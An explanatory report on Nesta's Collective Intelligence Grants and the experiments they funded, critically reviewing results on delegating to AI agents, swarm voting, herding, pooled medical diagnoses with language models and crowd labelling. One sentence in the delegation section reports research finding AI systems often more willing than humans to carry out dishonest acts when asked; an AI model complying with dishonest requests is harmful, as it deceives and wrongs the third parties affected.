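# Nesta's Collective Intelligence Grants programme and the experiments it funded

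## What was the programme, and what did it pay for?

Between 2018 and 2021, the British foundation Nesta ran three rounds of small grants called the Collective Intelligence Grants. They paid for 30 experiments in how groups of people can use data and artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle social problems. The subjects ranged from leftover bread in Hong Kong to cholera in Kenya. Universities, charities and companies received the grants and ran all the experiments.

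Nesta is a charity that supports innovation for public benefit. It started in 1998 with a £250 million endowment from the National Lottery, according to BusinessCloud, a technology news site. In 2018 it set up a Centre for Collective Intelligence Design, and the grants were one of the Centre's first projects. Nesta uses "collective intelligence" to mean what a group can know or do when people pool information, ideas and judgement, often with the help of technology. Its example is the Oxford English Dictionary, which thousands of nineteenth-century volunteers helped to write by sending in words and their histories. A present-day example is a flood map that Jakarta residents update by reporting high water on Twitter. People in the field call such contributors a crowd, whether or not they are paid.

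The Centre funded experiments because, although there were many promising projects, it believed "we still know relatively little about what works", as it wrote in *Combining Crowds and Machines*, Nesta's June 2020 report on the first round. It also thought the money was going to AI instead. Nesta noted in a paper on combining AI and collective intelligence that the UK government had put more than £1 billion into its AI strategy, and that AI companies had raised over £800 million in the first half of 2019 alone. Nesta gave no matching total for collective intelligence, and much of the AI money was commercial investment in products, so the comparison gives only a rough impression of scale, though one that is hard to dispute.

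### Three rounds

Nesta issued its first call in September 2018, offering up to £20,000 per experiment. It supported 12 experiments between March 2019 and January 2020. Nesta later gave the total as £250,000, although 12 grants of up to £20,000 would total at most £240,000.

For the second round, which opened in September 2019, Nesta found three co-funders and doubled the fund to £500,000. The call offered up to £30,000 each for about 16 experiments, but the final number was 15, with a maximum grant of £31,250. Nesta first announced a grant to the RadicalxChange Foundation and Oxfam Kenya to test whether a new voting method was better than traditional ones at drawing out women's priorities when people in Kenya help to set a public budget. The final list instead includes the International Organization for Migration (IOM), which changed its plan from a project about drought to one about displaced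 people in Iraq. The experiments were due to finish by December 2020, but the pandemic forced many teams to move workshops online or cancel them, and IOM was still collecting answers in May 2021. Nesta published the results that October in *Experiments in collective intelligence design 2.0*.

The third round was much smaller. In September 2020 Nesta asked for ideas that combined AI with a crowd and could help the UK recover from COVID-19 in a fairer and greener way. Only organisations incorporated in the UK could apply, though the earlier rounds had been open worldwide. Three experiments shared £90,000 and ran from April to December 2021.

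### What the co-funders wanted

Wellcome, a British foundation that funds science and health research, wanted to see how collective intelligence could involve the public in that research. It paid for five of the 15 second-round grants, and applicants for those had to show an overlap between science, health and the public. Nesta did not name the five, but in its announcement it mentioned patient-led research, medical diagnosis and peer learning among patients. These fit three entries in the table below (Just One Giant Lab, ISTC-CNR and IEIIT-CNR). The most likely candidates for the other two are Spotlab's work on diagnosing tropical diseases and Kenya Flying Labs' work on cholera.

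Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar established in 2004, described its contribution as helping to develop a technology at an early stage. The Cloudera Foundation was the charitable arm of a Silicon Valley data company. Its chief executive, Claudia Juech, expected that communities that help to gather and use their own data would begin to close the gaps in data sets that underrepresent poor and marginalised people.

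The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation replaces the Cloudera Foundation in the 2021 report because of a merger. In March 2021 the two foundations announced that Cloudera's would transfer its staff, a $9 million endowment and $3 million in grants to McGovern, a $1.5 billion philanthropy for data science and AI (VentureBeat, *Cloudera Foundation merger strengthens data science and AI support for nonprofits*, 2021). McGovern expected to complete the deal by the middle of the year, and Juech signed the foreword to Nesta's report in October as a McGovern vice president.

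### How the Centre chose, and what it meant by an experiment

In the second and third rounds, applicants began with a short expression of interest. Nesta offered video calls to shortlisted applicants, partly to check that each proposal was an experiment and not a request for project money. Full applications then went to Nesta specialists and outside advisers. Nesta's *Collective Intelligence Grants* page lists eight outside advisers for the second round, including the astrophysicist Chris Lintott, who runs the volunteer research platform Zooniverse, and Julien Cornebise, an early researcher at the AI company DeepMind. The Centre's own team scored the proposals and made the final decisions. It looked for novelty, sound method, a capable team and lessons that would apply beyond one narrow setting. By the third round it also wanted a testable "if… then…" hypothesis and a plan for recruiting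 a diverse crowd, according to Nesta's *Call for ideas*.

Besides funding grantees, Nesta ran workshops, publicised findings and introduced grantees to possible partners. The Centre's researchers could also help with experimental design. In the third round, Nesta kept an open online list where universities could look for charities with problems suited to their methods. In return, grantees had to make their results public, including failures.

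Understanding the results requires two ideas, the control group and statistical significance. A control group consists of participants who do not get the tool or treatment being tested, which gives researchers a basis for comparison. When the University of Edinburgh tested ways of recommending projects to volunteers, for example, it randomly divided 125 people into five groups. Four received recommendations, each from a different algorithm, and the fifth, the control group, saw only the website's usual promotions. A difference between groups is statistically significant if it is too large to be readily explained by chance. By the usual convention, written as p<0.05, a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the tool had no effect. A significant difference may still be too small to matter, and it may not recur with other people. A small experiment can also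 easily miss a real effect. The number of participants varied enormously among the grantees. The human rights organisation HURIDOCS tried its search tool on five users, while King's College London recruited more than 12,000 people.

### The thirty experiments

The table lists each lead grantee and a simplified version of the question it set out to answer. The second-round entries follow Nesta's list of grantees, except that IOM's question is the later one about Iraq. In the table, natural language processing means software that analyses human text. Citizen science is research in which volunteers gather or analyse the data, and a crowdworker is someone who does small tasks for pay on an online platform. ISTC-CNR and IEIIT-CNR are institutes of the Italian National Research Council.

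| Round | Grantee | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vrije Universiteit Brussel | Do people cooperate better against a shared risk when programs act for them? |
| 1 | Unanimous AI | Can "swarm" software help divided voters agree better than voting does? |
| 1 | ISTC-CNR | Can software agents offset social bias in group decisions? |
| 1 | Fast Familiar | Can digital storytelling help teenagers see other perspectives? |
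| 1 | Hong Kong Baptist University | Can a platform help volunteers coordinate the rescue of unsold bread? |
| 1 | HURIDOCS | Does searching by meaning help human rights workers build a shared database? |
| 1 | Alan Turing Institute | Can natural language processing help citizens get heard on digital democracy platforms? |
| 1 | CitizenLab | Can language software speed up officials' response to citizens' ideas? |
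| 1 | Behavioural Insights Team | Which teacher feedback works best in maths, and will teachers adopt it? |
| 1 | Swansea University | Can machine learning turn footage of airstrikes in Yemen into legal evidence? |
| 1 | University of Southampton | What improves crowdworkers' analysis of disaster tweets? |
| 1 | University of Edinburgh | Do personal recommendations make citizen scientists more active? |
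| 2 | Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team | Does machine learning make human mappers faster and better? |
| 2 | ISTC-CNR | Can software merge doctors' separate diagnoses into a more accurate one? |
| 2 | neu (Augmented Thinking) | Does a search engine built for lucky finds make groups more creative? |
| 2 | Samurai Labs | Can volunteers and an AI detector reduce harassment on Reddit? |
| 2 | Spotlab | Can people playing online games train diagnostic AI as well as physicians? |
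| 2 | Birkbeck, University of London | Does an algorithm that preserves diversity of opinion improve group forecasts? |
| 2 | University of Bristol | Can a swarm of small robots help a crowd reach informed consensus? |
| 2 | IEIIT-CNR | Can diabetes patients learn from similar patients who manage well? |
| 2 | University of Nottingham | How do groups share scarce resources, and how does behaviour spread? |
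| 2 | Umbrellium | Do shared measurement and action sustain habits that cut air pollution? |
| 2 | Dovetail Labs | Does citizen science change people's minds about emotion-recognition software? |
| 2 | Kenya Flying Labs | Can real-time data help reduce cholera outbreaks? |
| 2 | Just One Giant Lab and Open Humans Foundation | Does matching people to projects make patient-led research easier? |
| 2 | Swisscontact | Can Bolivian farmers' own weather reports produce better alerts? |
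| 2 | International Organization for Migration | Can displaced Iraqis improve an index of conditions for return? |
| 3 | DigVentures | Can a crowd train AI to find unknown archaeological sites? |
| 3 | University of Manchester | Can a crowd-trained model suggest lower-carbon recipes that people accept? |
| 3 | King's College London | Can AI rate how readable charts are, and do people trust its ratings? |

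Nesta drew seven insights from the first round and six priorities for future research from the second. Its 2021 report consists of articles by the journalist Ian Steadman and relies on interviews with the grantees, so it is a weaker guide to method than a scientific paper.

### What the third round found

There was no third report. Steadman wrote an article on each of the three experiments for Nesta's website, and the teams presented their findings at a Nesta event on 31 March 2022.

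DigVentures, which runs archaeological projects with the public, worked with the company ArchAI to search 220 square kilometres of County Durham for archaeological sites. The official record of historic sites there, which planners consult before anyone builds, held about 3,500 entries, some of them vague and a century old. After a five-week online class, volunteers spent two weeks outlining possible sites on maps and laser scans of the ground. Nesta's *Using crowdsourcing & AI to generate new archaeological discoveries* reports that they marked 3,670 features, of which 1,309 were already in the record. The team estimated that adding the new ones raised the record's accuracy from 88 to 94 per cent.

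The next step, training an AI on the volunteers' outlines, mostly failed. More than 90 per cent of the labels marked the ridges that old ploughing leaves in fields, so the software had few examples of anything else. Some volunteers had also drawn burial mounds over 100 metres wide, when real ones rarely exceed 15 metres. "For most classes of sites it didn't work at all," said ArchAI's founder, Iris Kramer. DigVentures' *Where It All Began* is more positive, presenting the pilot as proof that citizens and AI could fill the gaps together. It also counts 150 participants, while Nesta counts 100. On the AI, Kramer's account deserves more weight because she was describing the failure of her own software. The volunteers' part of the experiment worked well, and DigVentures has continued the project, which won an honorary mention in the EU Prize for Citizen Science in 2025.

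The Manchester team, with the climate agency E.Mission, collected 587 recipes that 130 people normally used. They highlighted the ingredient with the highest emissions in each dish and asked participants what they would use instead. They didn't tell participants that the study was about carbon, so the swaps were ones people would actually cook. A neural network trained on four fifths of the answers matched the crowd's choices in the remaining fifth with 85 per cent accuracy, but it did much worse on new recipes. Eggs were especially difficult because they often bind a dish together and have no simple substitute.

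Finally, participants installed a browser extension that proposed swaps as they looked at recipes. Nesta's *Looking at how AI could reduce the carbon footprint of your dinner* reports that the extension made a suggestion in 80 per cent of cases and that people accepted a quarter of those. E.Mission put the average cut in a meal's footprint at 80 per cent. That figure presumably covers only the meals that people changed, because they accepted a swap in only about one case in five. Nesta mentions no control group, and volunteers who know they are being observed may be more willing than usual to make swaps. The saving of 3.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per participant is therefore best read as what willing people can achieve when prompted.

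King's College London had the largest crowd. Its researchers, with colleagues at Google and the University of Vienna, made 1,040 charts about weather and air pollution, varying one feature at a time, and asked 12,179 people on three online platforms whether they could explain each chart and would trust it. They hoped to train a model on the answers, but the results differed between platforms. Nesta's *Can AI models be trained to assess the accuracy of charts?* explains that doughnut charts came out as the most readable on one, bar charts on another and pie charts on the third, and that each set of findings was statistically significant on its own. The team dropped the model and ran the later stages on a single platform. There, people showed a weak tendency to follow other humans' verdicts when they saw them before judging, and the AI's when they saw them afterwards. It is unknown whether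 even that would hold on another platform. The difference between platforms is the more useful finding, because many studies of crowds, including others that Nesta funded, recruit from only one.

### The appeal for £10 million, and the Centre since

Nesta wanted the grants to attract larger ones. In 2020 it wrote that "the first major funder to put £10 million into this field" could make a lasting impact on it. That is about twelve times what all three rounds offered together. Nesta had in mind UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder, along with private foundations, and it cited a €6 million European Commission fund as a sign that other funders were acting. In October 2021 it reported that the UK still had no dedicated large-scale funding for such research. Academic interest has grown since then. *Artificial intelligence for collective intelligence* (Bullock, Ajmeri and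 colleagues, 2024) sets out a national research strategy for the field.

The third round is the latest on Nesta's page for the programme. The Centre is still running in 2026, now named the Centre for Collective Intelligence, but it now mainly designs public engagement and builds the digital tools for it. The recent work Nesta lists includes a study for the Electoral Commission of public views on party funding, and a method, developed with the government's Incubator for AI, for measuring public confidence in AI tools used in public services.

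## Can AI help groups cooperate, decide and forecast?

Seven of the thirty experiments tested ways to help a group act together or reach a joint decision. Three of them, all from the first round, were the source of three of the seven insights in Nesta's 2020 report: delegating decisions to AI, letting voters "swarm", and using AI to stop people following the herd.

### The Brussels game

The Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel used the collective-risk dilemma, a game devised to study climate policy. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they have left; otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose everything.

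If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If the group misses the target, a player who paid nothing has a one in ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average, while a player who paid 20 keeps an average of only 2. A player does best by paying nothing while the other five cover the target at 24 each, which leaves that player with 40 and the others with 16. But if the other five pay only 20 each, the pot reaches 100 and falls short, so a sixth player who pays nothing gives up a certain 20 for an average of 4.

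In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) showed that when the pot ends at exactly 120, no player could have done better by paying a different amount, provided nobody paid more than the risk multiplied by the starting money (here 36 units). If nobody pays, no player would gain by paying alone either, because one person's 40 units cannot reach 120. Players therefore have good reason to cooperate only if they expect the others to.

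The Brussels team wanted to know whether people would manage this better through an artificial agent, a program that follows set rules on a person's behalf. In one version of the experiment, participants chose one of five agents and then watched it play. Three of the agents paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units per round. A fourth, the "compensator", paid only if the other five players had put in a total of 10 units or less in the previous round. The fifth, the "reciprocal" agent, paid only if they had put in 10 or more. The agents were labelled with letters so that their names wouldn't hint at which was generous. In another version, participants set an agent's opening payment and its responses themselves. The team also grouped three people with three agents copied from successful groups, without telling them which players were agents.

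| Who played | Groups that reached 120 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made agents | 13 of 15 | 86.7% |
| Six customised agents | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people, three agents | 11 of 16 | 68.8% |

These figures come from *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022). Nesta gives 64 per cent for the groups of people, but 12 groups cannot produce that percentage. Those 12 groups came from an earlier experiment on uncertain deadlines, reported in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020). Both experiments used the same rules and mainly university students, but the team did not randomly assign people to play or delegate.

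The small number of groups is a bigger problem. The 48 people in the customised condition made only eight groups, so a single group's result changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives p≈0.36 for ready-made agents against people and about 0.20 when both kinds of delegation are combined, so chance could easily explain the difference. The pandemic prevented the team from running more sessions.

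Nesta attributed the higher success rate to people picking agents that served the group. Some evidence supports this. Participants chose the agent that always paid 4 and the reciprocal agent more often than a mathematical model predicted, and less often chose the agent that never paid. Among those who customised an agent, only 8 per cent made one that never paid. The team suggests that delegation works as a commitment, because people settle on a plan and cannot abandon it partway through the game when someone else lets them down.

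If so, AI may have little to do with it. Each agent's rules fit in a sentence. The 2022 paper also cites an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people acted more fairly through programmed agents, but just as fairly when they simply stated in advance what they would do in each situation.

Asked about a further game, 75.3 per cent of participants who had picked a ready-made agent said they would rather play themselves, as did 64.6 per cent of those who had customised one. One possible reason, according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), is that delegation left some members of a group much richer than others. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought humans had paid in more than the agents, when the agents had paid in very slightly more.

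### Delegation in later experiments

Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger test, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 460 people online and put them in 115 groups of four. The target was 80 units and the risk was 50 per cent, so contributing a fair share and contributing nothing had the same average payoff of 20 units. Some groups played for themselves and others programmed agents. Some could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round, while others could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4. People could reprogram their agents before a surprise second game.

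With three possible payments, people who delegated put more into the pot than those who played for themselves, but their groups reached the target no more often. With five, the groups that delegated did significantly worse. About half of them succeeded, compared with 91 per cent of the groups that played for themselves. Across both versions, 42 of 71 delegating groups succeeded in the first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played for themselves.

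Delegating groups had trouble hitting the target precisely. People who play for themselves can see in round eight that the pot is short and pay a little more, but an agent keeps to its program, so some groups overshot and others just missed. In the three-payment version, the delegating groups averaged almost 92 units in the first game, well over the 80 they needed, but their success rate was no better. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better* (2024), by four of the same researchers, describes a model in which delegation usually raised success. The model assumed that people make mistakes as they play and that agents carry out their instructions perfectly. The experiment suggests that the ability to adjust matters more than the model allowed for.

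Delegation did have one clear advantage. After a failure, people with agents raised their contributions in the second game, whereas groups playing for themselves tended to contribute less than groups that had succeeded. That may matter for recurring problems. Still, Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, told his university, VUB, that artificial agents are "not a magical solution".

Results from other games are less favourable. Terrucha and Nils Köbis are running a programme designed for 3,200 participants, who can write rules for an agent, set its goals, choose its training data or prompt a language model. The German research centre RC Trust (2026) reports that, in the first results, delegation made people more generous in the Dictator Game, where one player alone decides how to divide some money, but less cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift Game, where the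 outcome depends on both players. People were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, which does not suggest concern for the common good.

In an experiment with 3,552 people, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that fairness, trust and cooperation fell when a language model could decide for the other player (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*). In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports on research it led in which AI systems were often more likely than humans to comply when people asked them to act dishonestly on their behalf.

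Someone who delegates today would probably use a language model, and Huynh and colleagues had five of them play the Brussels game at risks from zero to certainty. Four of the five paid roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which choice had the higher expected payoff but hardly changed what they paid. Groups of copies of one cooperative model therefore did well. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models, however, a single player that stopped paying in the last round often caused a group that was exactly on course to miss its target. Terrucha and colleagues found much the same weakness in the simpler agents.

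Nesta's advice, "To make better collective decisions, delegate to AI", was too strong for the evidence in 2020 and is harder to defend now. Delegating to AI can make people contribute more in some games, but whether the group benefits depends on the rules, the risk and whether anyone can correct the agents in time.

### Swarming against the ballot

Unanimous AI sells a platform called Swarm AI for making group decisions. For its experiment it recruited Labour and Conservative supporters with differing views on Brexit and asked them to rank lists of government priorities. In a swarm, everyone logs in at once and sees up to six options around the edge of a hexagon, with a puck in the middle. Each person uses a mouse or touchscreen to move a magnet that pulls the puck, so everyone can watch the group's preference form and either hold out or give way. The groups picked the least important option,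 removed it and repeated this until two were left, then chose the more important one. Algorithms trained on how groups behave, not on the subject under discussion, moderated the process.

Before swarming, the participants had ranked the same options individually. The researchers combined those rankings into two lists, one by majority vote and one by the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place on each ballot. Suppose nine voters rank defence, health and housing. Four rank them defence, health, housing; three rank them housing, health, defence; and two rank them health, housing, defence. If only first choices count, defence wins with four votes, though five voters put it last. Under the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, health wins with 11 points, against 8 each for defence and housing. The Borda count also uses voters' lower choices, so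 it would not be surprising if people preferred its lists.

Of the 237 participants, 67 did the ranking and swarming that produced the lists, and the other 170 only judged them. Everyone ranked the three lists from 1 (most satisfying) to 3. On which issues the government should prioritise, the people who had made the lists gave the swarm's list an average rank of 1.73, the Borda list 1.82 and the majority list 2.24. Both differences from the majority list were statistically significant. They had no significant preference on the other two questions, about the government's objectives and immigration. The 170 who only judged the lists significantly preferred both the swarm and Borda lists to the majority list on two of the three questions, and on both of those the Borda list scored slightly better than the swarm's.

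Some of these averages look wrong. If everyone gives out a 1, a 2 and a 3, the three averages must add up to 6, but on government issues they add up to 5.79 for the participants and 5.62 for the outsiders. Tied ranks could explain this, as could an error in Nesta's web version of the report, which software generated from a PDF. The conference paper *Prioritizing Policy Objectives in Polarized Groups using Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (Willcox, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) puts the swarm's lists 9.6 per cent ahead of the majority lists among participants and 6.5 per cent ahead among outsiders. It also reports that only the swarm's lists pleased outsiders more than they pleased the people who had made them. But in Nesta's averages, outsiders were slightly less happy than participants with the swarm's list on every question.

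The two accounts do agree that the Borda count also often beat majority voting. On its page about the experiment, Nesta acknowledges that swarming and the Borda count gave similar satisfaction. The result is credible, partly because it does not help the company, whose staff included two of the paper's four authors. Nesta's line "Want happier voters? Let them swarm!" leaves out this simpler way to make voters about as happy. A Borda count needs only a ballot and some addition, and voters can fill in the ballot whenever they like, whereas a swarm needs everyone online at the same time.

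### Slowing down the herd

Herding means following the majority's view instead of one's own information. The Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies (ISTC) in Rome, which later applied related methods to medical diagnosis, tried to reduce it with software that delays agreement. Groups of five played two games. In one, they used samples that could mislead to judge which of two number sequences gave the higher values. In the other, they saw pictures of sharks and tuna for a couple of seconds each and had to pick the one with the most sharks. Each player started with 80 points and lost 2 for every look after the first ten rounds. The group kept its points only if at least 75 per cent of its members (four of the five) agreed on the right answer.

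Some groups saw what share of members currently favoured each option, and some also saw its average rating from members. In another condition, software agents mediated between the players. Each agent collected information about the players' choices, then endorsed an option or remained undecided. The number of endorsements showed the system's estimate of how likely an option was to be right. At first the software weighted all options equally, so an early lead among the players did not appear on the screen. Later it gave more weight to popular options to help the group reach agreement.

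| What players saw | Sequences, correct | Sharks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (played alone) | 19 of 75 (25%) | 47 of 100 (47%) |
| Others' choices | 11 of 27 (41%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Choices and average ratings | 8 of 26 (31%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Choices filtered by agents | 12 of 25 (48%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |

The agents came top in both games, but few of the differences are large enough to trust. In the shark game, Fisher's exact test gives p≈0.05, the usual threshold, for the agents against groups that saw each other's choices directly. With so many possible comparisons, one or two such results could turn up by chance. The agents' leads in that game over people playing alone (54 per cent to 47) and over groups that saw average ratings, which can be displayed without agents, are both well within the range of chance.

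Groups that saw others' choices succeeded 25 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for people alone, a nominally significant difference (p≈0.04) that seems to show herding. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a group succeeded only if four members were right together. Five people who never spoke, each with a 47 per cent chance of being right, would meet that standard only about 15 per cent of the time, so the groups did rather well by comparison.

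Nesta suggested that people trust others too much when a problem is hard. It called the sequence game "simple" and the shark game "complex", yet people on their own did far worse at the simple one, and worse than if they had tossed a coin, probably because the samples were misleading. Keeping a majority from swaying people until they have explored for themselves is a sensible idea, and the Rome experiment is a reason to test it again with more groups. Nesta's description of it as "a promising area deserving of more research" is fairer than its headline advice to use AI to counter herd behaviour.

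### Forecasts, fish and robots

At Birkbeck, Jason Burton and Ulrike Hahn used an algorithm to control who saw whose forecast, so that people could learn from one another without all shifting in the same direction. The average of many forecasts is often accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If five people guess 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 and the answer is 100, their average is exactly right. But if they all see the guess of 140 first and move halfway towards it, the average rises to 120.

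The team reported an improvement, but the differences between its treatments were not statistically significant. People may have forecast better just because they reconsidered their forecasts, no matter whose forecasts they saw. Nesta wrote in 2021 that the team had "deduced ways" in which adjusting the flow of information can improve the wisdom of crowds, which makes the result sound more certain than it was.

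The University of Nottingham studied shared resources that people can exhaust, such as fish stocks and groundwater. It used a game with 470 people to examine whether better communication between groups might stop them from taking too much. The University of Bristol took a swarm of small robots to a shopping centre to see whether they could help people find common ground on divisive subjects such as climate change. Nesta presented both experiments as explorations of what might work.

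The theatre company Fast Familiar and the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer made *If I Were You*, a digital novel that used little or no AI. Two groups play it on tablets in separate rooms. Each group follows a different teenager, Nat or Jamie, and gets different information about a third character, Saff. One group might describe Saff as brave and inspiring, and the other as an extremist. The groups make decisions that change the story in both rooms, then meet to find out what the others saw.

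In all seven sessions with students aged 13 to 17, the groups misjudged how the other main character felt. Adults mostly got it right, but there was only one adult session. Afterwards, 84 per cent of participants said the experience had helped them see other perspectives. But there was no control group, and self-reports cannot show whether participants became better at judging what others feel.

### Nesta's call for decision tools

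In 2021 Nesta made tools for collective decisions one of its six priorities. More and more applicants wanted to use crowds to gather or label data for machine learning, and Nesta saw a "critical innovation gap" in digital tools that help people decide together. It asked for more research to improve methods such as Birkbeck's and to test them in other settings and with other people. This was reasonable, since most of these experiments involved few groups. Funders of this research should also ask for a comparison with the simplest alternative, as Unanimous AI provided when it included the Borda count.

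## Do people and AI do better together than apart?

Nesta's Centre worked on the premise that people and machines can do more together than either can alone. Testing this requires measuring how people alone, AI alone, and the two combined perform on the same task. According to Nesta's descriptions, none of the six experiments below measured all three in one trial. The medical diagnosis experiment came closest, through research that followed the grant.

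### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

The Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx) runs an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. A user reads the patient's symptoms and test results, then enters one diagnosis or a ranked list. The person who submitted the case knows the correct diagnosis. ISTC, the Rome institute that had tried to reduce herding, worked with Human Dx and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development to see whether software could combine many users' answers into a better one.

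Answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer, are easy to combine by counting votes. Open-ended diagnoses are harder to combine because doctors may use different names for the same illness. In earlier research on Human Dx, experts matched the answers by hand. They grouped the different names for the correct diagnosis but not those for wrong ones, which gave the correct diagnosis an unfair advantage.

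Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) explain the automatic method in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*. The software first removes filler words from each answer, turns British spellings into American ones and plurals into singulars, and identifies acronyms. Then it looks for an exact match in SNOMED CT, a standard collection of clinical terms that gives each concept a number and a list of synonyms. This produces a knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts in which "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" are one concept and "sleep apnea" is another. Finally, the software gives each doctor's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and adds up the points for each concept.

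Suppose three doctors consider a patient with chest pain:

| Doctor | First choice (1 point) | Second choice (½ point) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Acid reflux | Heart attack |
| B | Myocardial infarction | Pericarditis |
| C | Pericarditis | MI |

"Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" mean the same thing, so the software adds their points together. That gives a heart attack 2 points and puts it top, although only one doctor put it first. If the software treated every phrase as a separate diagnosis, pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) would come top with 1.5 points.

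The team tested the method on 1,333 cases, each with answers from ten randomly chosen users. A single user's top three diagnoses included the right one 46 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for ten users pooled. Two years earlier, Nesta had reported 57.5 and 92 per cent. Kurvers and colleagues do not mention those figures in their main text, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Stricter marking could explain much of it, since the lower figures count only exact matches with the correct concept. When the team also accepted the next broader or narrower concept, accuracy rose substantially for groups of every size. Nesta may also have used an earlier analysis or a different selection of cases.

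The published figures are safer to quote, though the gain from pooling is about 30 percentage points in both accounts. The paper's acknowledgements list Nesta among the funders. The study's main weakness is that an expert panel chose the cases for teaching and may have left out very difficult or rare ones.

### Adding language models

In that experiment, people made all the medical judgements and the software only merged them. The same partners then added AI diagnoses in an EU project called HACID, which ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to ISTC-CNR. Nesta was also a partner, and one of its aims was to test ways of involving users in designing and evaluating the technology. The project also worked with the UK's Met Office to help climate scientists find the information that cities and others need to adapt to climate change.

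The medical study, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), used 2,133 Human Dx cases and 40,762 diagnoses from physicians. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. They pooled the answers much as before, but gave more weight to sources that had done well. To avoid overstating the method's accuracy, they set the weights using a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest, repeating this with different splits.

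Four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five pooled beat 85 per cent of physicians. Even so, adding one physician's answer improved the results of every model, because physicians and models tended to miss different diagnoses. Single physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49 per cent of cases, and individual models did so in 34 to 54 per cent. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, a single physician named it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55 to 65 per cent of the time.

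SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so different sources tend to agree on right answers more than on wrong ones. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, particularly when the models were wrong. A reasonably accurate physician is therefore more useful than another model for catching a model's mistakes.

In *Hybrid collective intelligence*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, project coordinator Vito Trianni calls this one of the few demonstrations of "a real synergy" between experts and AI. That was true for the models of the time: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large, which came out between March 2023 and March 2024. But the newest of them is now more than two and a half years old and several generations behind current models.

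The models' age matters because physicians helped the weakest model most and the best model least. Physicians might add little to a much better model, or even lower its accuracy if their answers had too much weight. Human Dx still has the cases and the physicians' answers, so the team could test this by giving the cases to current models. The use of written cases is also a limitation, because a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

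### Independent answers or advice?

In the Human Dx studies, no doctor saw the AI's answer before giving a diagnosis. Most real systems instead show people the AI's recommendation and let them decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared that arrangement with one in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The comparison used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos.

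The alternative was more accurate in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own view accepted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71 per cent of such cases. People who received wrong advice were better at rejecting it, doing so 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the tiebreaker. The alternative was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. It costs more, because between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a second person, and it didn't guarantee a better result than AI alone.

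The same problem with advice occurs when physicians use newer AI for diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI help improved physicians' results most for extremely rare diseases, but physicians sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's incorrect one.

### People label, machines search

Spotlab, a company in Madrid, instead used people to train the AI. Its game, SpotWarriors, shows players what a disease looks like under the microscope and asks them to find the same signs in other images. More than 1,000 schoolchildren took part in 50 workshops, and adults played too. Spotlab trained a neural network on the players' answers for about 700 images, then tested it on 7,600 others. Nesta reports that the network was right about 93 per cent of the time, whether adults or children had supplied the labels. It was about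 as accurate as a model trained on experts' labels, and as medical professionals in Spain and Kenya who judged images remotely.

Spotlab needed about 20 players per image to match an expert. If each player judges an image correctly 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of five players will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 21 about 97 per cent. Adding players also helps when they mark a spot on an image, because correct marks cluster around the parasite and mistaken ones are scattered. More players do not help if they all make the same mistake, such as taking a speck of dye for a parasite.

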